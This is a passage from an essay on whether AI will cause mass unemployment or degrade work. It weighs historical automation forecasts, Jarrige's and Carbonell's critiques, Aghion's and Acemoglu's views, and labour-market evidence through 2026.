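The American economy then added about 15 million jobs by the end of 2000. Rifkin's forecast looks more accurate for factories alone. American manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, though Chinese imports and the financial crisis caused many of the losses. Jarrige mentions Rifkin only briefly, as one of the "prophets and futurologists" of the 1990s. He recalls that they also called for shorter working hours and for sharing out the work, so the same forecast was both a threat and a promise.

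Carbonell, in *Le futur du travail*, notices the same thing in reactions to "lights-out" factories, which can run in the dark because no one works in them. Pessimists expect the idle population of Vonnegut's novel, while optimists expect the life of leisure that the socialist Paul Lafargue wanted in the nineteenth century. Both groups assume that the machines will work as advertised. But Tesla tried to automate much of its car assembly line, and in 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that the company had automated too much.

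### The robot forecasts of the 2010s

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to these judgments, using nine measures of how much a job demanded dexterity, creativity and social skill, which they considered hard for machines. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, and counted jobs as high risk if their occupation scored above 70%. They were estimating what would become technically possible and did not predict how many jobs employers would actually automate.

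Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the American figure at 9% in a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They used a survey that asked individual workers what they did. Frey and Osborne's model gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of being automated, but many clerks also deal with colleagues and customers, which is harder to automate. Frey and Osborne's figure of 47% was higher largely because their model treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same job.

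Other forecasts varied just as widely. The CGT's *La robotisation et les nouvelles technologies*, a French trade union brochure from about 2019, lists estimates from 9% of jobs in France to 54% in the European Union. According to the brochure, people expected in 2004 that supermarket cashiers would disappear, but ten years later there were only 10% fewer. It also argues more generally that if machines were replacing workers on a huge scale, each remaining worker would be producing much more, yet productivity growth had been slowing for four decades. American unemployment, about 7% when Frey and Osborne wrote, had halved by the end of 2019.

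Some workers did lose their jobs to robots. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and found, as Saint-Paul reports in *Robots*, that each additional industrial robot destroyed 6.2 jobs in the surrounding area. La Fabrique de l'industrie, a think tank close to French manufacturers, stresses instead in *Automatisation, emploi et travail* (2016) that industry grew faster where it used more robots, and that Germany and Sweden kept many industrial jobs. But as with the steam engines, growth may have come before the machines, and some of the jobs may have been won from competitors abroad.

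The forecasts reached French politics in the 2017 presidential campaign, when candidates debated a tax on robots, much as the knitters of the Oise had wanted a duty on circular frames. That spring Jarrige published "Promesses robotiques et liquidation du politique" ("Robotic promises and the liquidation of politics") in the review *Esprit*. According to *Le problème technique, Esprit, n° 433, mars-avril 2017* (Rolland-Villemot, 2018), he argues that the desire for robots makes up for a lack of political ideas. He connects it with technological solutionism, which treats social problems as if they only needed a technical fix, and says that the obsession with innovation helps to do away with politics. This criticism would apply even if robots never put anyone out of work. For instance, a government that expects robots to look after the elderly can put off deciding how many carers to employ and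 what to pay them.

### What a failed forecast proves

The forecasters of the 1930s mistook the effects of a slump for those of machines. Wiener foresaw automatic factories but misjudged how fast they would come and how much other work the economy would create. Frey and Osborne seem to have misjudged which jobs were exposed. They estimated the probability of automation at about 4% for writers and 79% for lorry drivers, yet computers could write fluent prose while most lorries still had drivers. These mistakes don't show that machines cannot cause mass unemployment, but people who repeat a prediction that has failed several times need to explain what has changed.

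The telephone operators, like the hand-spinners, had good reason to fear machines, whatever the national totals showed. Many forecasts have failed, but the next one could still be right. In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. The number of horses grew as railways spread in the nineteenth century, because people and goods still had to get to and from the stations. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the remaining work. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The comparison has limits, since people, unlike horses, can retrain, vote and own machines. But it does show that new demand protects workers only while they can do some of the work better or more cheaply than a machine.

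Another paper called *Robots* (2017) considers what might happen if that condition failed and governments did not share out the gains. In one scenario, wages fall to the minimum needed to live, and the population shrinks until only the people who own robots are left. In another, new technology makes living so cheap that everyone else survives on very low pay. In both scenarios, low wages would harm workers even if the unemployment rate did not rise.

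## What does Jarrige say about AI, and does the comparison with the past hold?

Jarrige set out his view of AI in November 2025, when he reviewed Carbonell's *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("An Augmented Taylorism") for the online journal *La Vie des idées*. He agrees with so much of the book that their arguments are easy to confuse. The analysis of work is Carbonell's. Jarrige also attacks people who present AI as inevitable, and regrets that Carbonell did not study workers resisting it.

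### Carbonell's augmented Taylorism

Before turning to AI, Carbonell studied the car industry. His 2018 thesis was about workers at the Peugeot factory in Mulhouse, in Alsace, after the financial crisis. As Jarrige points out, carmaking suits a study of automation because it uses a lot of expensive machinery but still needs many people for assembly and painting.

In the new book, Carbonell thinks companies use AI to simplify, standardize or split up jobs at every level of qualification. He therefore regards it as a more radical form of Taylorism and only secondarily as something new. He rejects two common views of AI, that it makes jobs more skilled and that it removes jobs in the middle of the pay scale while leaving those at the top and bottom, which economists call polarization.

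His cases are journalists, cancer doctors and translators, all highly trained. A translator who corrects a machine's draft spends the day looking for errors instead of choosing the sentences. Carbonell calls this "a loss of control of the creative gesture" and the wider process "machinic dispossession".

AI systems also depend on human work. Jarrige connects the book with the work of the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who showed in 2019 that digital automation had shifted much work to badly paid people, mostly in poorer countries, who label images and moderate content. Carbonell adds that AI companies also take the work of writers, artists and scientists to train their models, even when it is under copyright.

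By autumn 2026 this kind of work had spread to manual trades. Guillaud (2026), in *Employés… à se remplacer*, describes a hairdresser near Dallas who wears a vest with five cameras while he cuts customers' hair. A company also pays him for the recording, which will help train robots. A woman who fits false nails earns more than the minimum wage this way, but says that once companies have captured the know-how "they no longer need you". General Electric's record-playback machines captured a machinist's movements in much the same way, but the tape could only repeat one part. The developers of these robots hope they will be able to cut the hair of people who weren't in the recordings.

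### Jarrige's attack on fatalism

Carbonell observes that the same debates about technology at work keep returning, "always as if for the first time". Jarrige agrees, though he grants that each period is "singular and unique". He is more worried by the fatalism he sees taking hold in large companies, schools and public administration, where he says nobody is allowed to raise objections or doubts.

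Jarrige singles out Philippe Aghion, a French economist who had shared the Nobel prize in economics a few weeks earlier for work on innovation and growth. He accuses Aghion of wanting to lift every restraint on AI in the name of progress and international competitiveness, and of leaving aside the technology's environmental and political consequences.

The charge is partly fair. Aghion (2025), in *Job maker or job taker?*, calls AI "an unavoidable technological revolution" and urges governments to speed up its adoption. But he also wants tougher competition policy against the dominant technology firms, and a Danish-style system in which the state supports and retrains people who lose their jobs. Mines Paris – PSL's *AI, a “runaway horse” to be tamed to transform the economy* (2026) reports that he rejects technological determinism and compares AI to a horse that will crash into a wall if nobody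 controls it. In November 2026 he urged the European Union to strengthen protections for workers, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026).

Aghion is therefore not fatalistic about the consequences of AI, but he takes its adoption for granted and discusses how to steer it and help the people it displaces. Jarrige wants schools, offices and towns to be able to refuse it. They would also disagree about the knitters of the Oise, who asked in 1848 for a duty on circular frames, because Aghion opposes taxes on robots. He thinks such taxes punish firms for becoming more productive and so discourage hiring.

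Competitiveness is a strong argument for a single firm to adopt AI, since it may otherwise lose customers to firms that do. The argument is weaker for everyone together, because firms that all adopt the same tool gain no advantage over one another, although their customers may pay less. The textile workers of Alsace saw the same difficulty when they asked for common limits on machines across several countries.

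### The new Luddites and their critics

Carbonell ends his book by calling for a "Luddite renewal", in which workers would regain democratic control over production, the organization of work and innovation. Jarrige supports the call and places it in a recent tradition. The American writer Kirkpatrick Sale hoped for a "neo-Luddite" movement against computers in the 1990s, and Pièces et main d'œuvre held Luddite cafés in Grenoble. In 2011 the historian David Edgerton published "In praise of Luddism" in *Nature*, asking scientists to abandon useless research.

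The sociologist Franck Cochoy, who studies markets at the University of Toulouse, took the opposite side in a June 2025 essay, "For anti-Luddism". According to a hostile open letter by Bonanni (2025), *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, Cochoy argues that people who deny AI an intelligence like their own are anthropocentric, which he compares to being racist or sexist. He would rather welcome AIs "among humans". He borrows a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which does not require a human brain. He has a serious point, because people have often defined intelligence in ways that excluded women, colonized peoples and animals.

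Jarrige dismisses this argument as strange and abstract without answering it. Bonanni replies that Cochoy reduces intelligence to calculation and leaves out understanding and ethical relations with others. But even if Cochoy is right about AI, he does not answer Carbonell's complaint. A translator can believe that the machine is intelligent and still object when her agency uses it to cut her pay. Her objection, like that of the knitters of Romilly who attacked the circular frames, does not depend on whether the machine is intelligent.

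A different criticism comes from inside the technocritical movement. In *La sommation technologique*, Irénée Régnauld rejects the simplifications made by both sides of the technology debate. Guillaud (2026) welcomes the book for this in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech* and describes the anti-technology camp as drifting into moralism.

Jarrige mainly regrets that Carbonell did not investigate how people are already resisting AI in offices, factories, schools and trade unions. He mentions associations that were campaigning against AI before the French municipal elections, and Dutch academics who asked universities to stop adopting it blindly. The University of Montpellier's *IAg* discusses a manifesto of "conscientious objection" to generative AI in education and research, which members of the French academic collective Atécopol published a month after Jarrige's review. Guillaud (2026),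 in *IA : un conflit de classe*, reports growing anger and thinks attitudes to AI now divide by class, with almost all of its supporters near the top. He offers this as a personal impression and admits that he tends to see things in black and white.

These are mostly protests by academics and campaigners. Hollywood's screenwriters got further in 2023, when they went on strike for almost five months and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. Their case supports Jarrige's view that workers can negotiate over a technology, but they had advantages that most translators lack, including a strong union and employers who could not easily replace them.

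### Is AI different from a loom?

Carbonell expects AI to change work without abolishing it. In a 2024 interview with PAC, a Belgian association, he ruled out mass job losses because, he said, a job consists of many tasks and new technology replaces only some of them. Aghion disagrees with him about almost everything else but makes a similar assumption. In a model he built with the economists Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, workers keep a share of national income however much firms automate, as long as some essential tasks remain hard to improve without people.

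The assumption matters because higher sales can save jobs, as in the example of the stockings, only while people still do part of the work. Suppose that an agency needs ten hours to translate a chapter, nine for drafting and one for checking. If AI does the drafting, the agency must sell ten times as many chapters to keep all its translators, which is difficult but possible. If AI can also do the checking, each chapter needs no human labour, and

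10,000 chapters × 0 hours = 0 hours.

No increase in sales will then bring the jobs back. The translators would have to find other work, as displaced workers did in the past when new industries needed people. But unlike a spinning machine, which could only spin, a sufficiently general AI could do that other work too.

Acemoglu (2026) presses this point in *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale*. The leading companies are trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most economically valuable tasks. If they succeed, he writes, automation will spread beyond particular sectors and routine jobs, with unprecedented consequences. Acemoglu had been sceptical about AI's economic effects, estimating in 2024 that it would raise output by only 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. He has since signed "We Must Act Now", which warns that AI could transform the economy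 faster and on a larger scale than the industrial revolution. According to *Les économistes commencent à se rallier à l'idée que l'IA détruit*, the signatories include 16 Nobel laureates. Like Jarrige, Acemoglu believes societies can choose another direction, and he wants companies to build tools that make workers' experience more valuable.

People might keep some work even if AI could do everything, because computing power is limited. Suppose an hour of computing can either earn $100 in drug design or produce a letter worth $20. The computer's owner will use it for drug design and leave the letter to a clerk. But once computing is so plentiful that an hour costs $2, nobody will pay the clerk more than $2 for the letter, so the clerk will still have work but won't earn enough to live on.

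The tasks that AI leaves to people are already shrinking in some fields. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. This weakens Carbonell's assumption that technology replaces only some tasks. However, METR's tasks are largely in software, so we can infer little from them about nursing or plumbing.

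When a model succeeds half the time, somebody also has to check which outputs are right. This is the checking work that Carbonell describes, and more reliable AI will remove some of it. Translators who now correct drafts may be in a similar position to the hand-loom weavers, who had work while machines could spin but not yet weave.

For these reasons, the history of looms and steam engines cannot show that AI will leave enough work for everyone. It is a better guide to who loses out first and who decides how a machine is used, because both depend on employers and laws as well as on what the machine can do.

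### The jobs so far

At the end of 2026 there was no mass unemployment. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) put American unemployment at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled. In France, the Direction générale du Trésor (2026), the economics department of the finance ministry, judged in June that AI's effect on total employment was relatively small for now. These findings are evidence against the claim that AI has already ended work, but they cannot show what better models will do. Unemployment rates also leave out people who have stopped looking for a job, just as the hand-spinners who lost their jobs went uncounted.

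Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count shows that some people are losing their jobs, but it is a poor measure of how many. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may use AI to avoid hiring, which no layoff count includes. Goldman also estimates that data centres have created 319,000 more construction jobs than the earlier trend would have. This fits the old argument that workers are needed to build the machines, though a builder's job usually ends when the building is finished.

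Aghion is more optimistic. He and his colleagues compared similar French firms and found that those that automated ended up employing more people, because they could sell better or cheaper products. He reports a similar result for firms using AI in Denmark. In June 2026, he said AI was already having a "slightly positive effect" on the number of workers (Ara, *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage*, 2026). But some of the extra jobs may come at the expense of rivals. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots took on more workers while their competitors shrank, and that employment in the industry as a whole fell.

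The clearest losses are among people starting their careers. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with many of the tasks. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively did not have significantly fewer employees overall than other firms. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found in payroll records a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no similar fall.

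Higher interest rates and a slower economy may explain part of this. If AI is responsible, the pattern resembles the American docks in 1960, where the agreement protected registered dockers and left younger men worse off. The result supports Carbonell on total employment so far, but it also suggests that by focusing on degraded jobs he could miss the harm to graduates who aren't hired at all.

Translators seem to face both problems. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American labour markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs without it. When the Society of Authors, a British union, surveyed its members in 2024, 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income.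 Struggling translators may have been more likely to reply. Still, Carbonell's statement that AI degrades translation more than it removes jobs understates the job losses.

New tasks could make up for some of these losses. David Autor and colleagues (2024) found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark and found that AI chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of them. Some teachers, for instance, now check whether pupils used a chatbot for their homework, which may or may not make the job better.

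### How to test the claim about control

Jarrige and Carbonell could be right that AI reduces workers' control even if unemployment never rises. But control and unemployment are connected, because people who cannot easily find another job have to put up with more from their employer. And if AI took over nearly all work, an argument about the quality of work would apply to very few people.

The claim needs to be tested against evidence that could count against it. If it is right, workers whose employers adopt AI should have less say over the pace and method of their work, learn less, or earn less per hour than similar workers elsewhere. If they gained on most of these measures, the claim would be wrong for them. The occupations Carbonell chose are not enough to establish the claim, because he could have picked others where AI has been more welcome.

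Some evidence goes against him. Aghion cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,179 customer support agents, some of whom received an AI tool that suggested replies. The tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14%, and by 35% among the less experienced and less skilled. These agents kept part of the improvement when the tool was down, so they had learned something. In an OECD survey of manufacturing and finance workers, conducted just before ChatGPT appeared, about three in five AI users said they enjoyed their work more because of it.

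Other findings support Carbonell's view. The support tool was trained on the work of the best agents, who gained little from it, and it made the others write more like them. Taylor similarly wanted to transfer skilled workers' knowledge to their managers. In Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found growths in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 22%. The study was observational, and other changes in the clinics may have contributed to the fall, but it suggests that highly trained people can lose a skill by relying on a machine.

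So far, AI has helped some beginners learn and may have weakened some experts' skills. These results are too mixed to support a general law of degradation. Hardly any of these studies measured who sets the pace or chooses the method, which is the part of the claim Jarrige cares about most.

AI could also give people more time away from work. Autonomy, a British think tank, calculated in 2023 that productivity gains from AI could allow more than a quarter of British workers to move to a 32-hour week within ten years. A worker must become 25% more productive to produce in 32 hours what now takes 40. The Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, roughly an hour a week, and most of them spent it on other tasks at work.

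Jarrige is right that this promise is old, but it has partly come true. French workers now average about half as many hours a year as in 1870. Machines made that reduction economically possible, and workers won much of it through strikes and laws.
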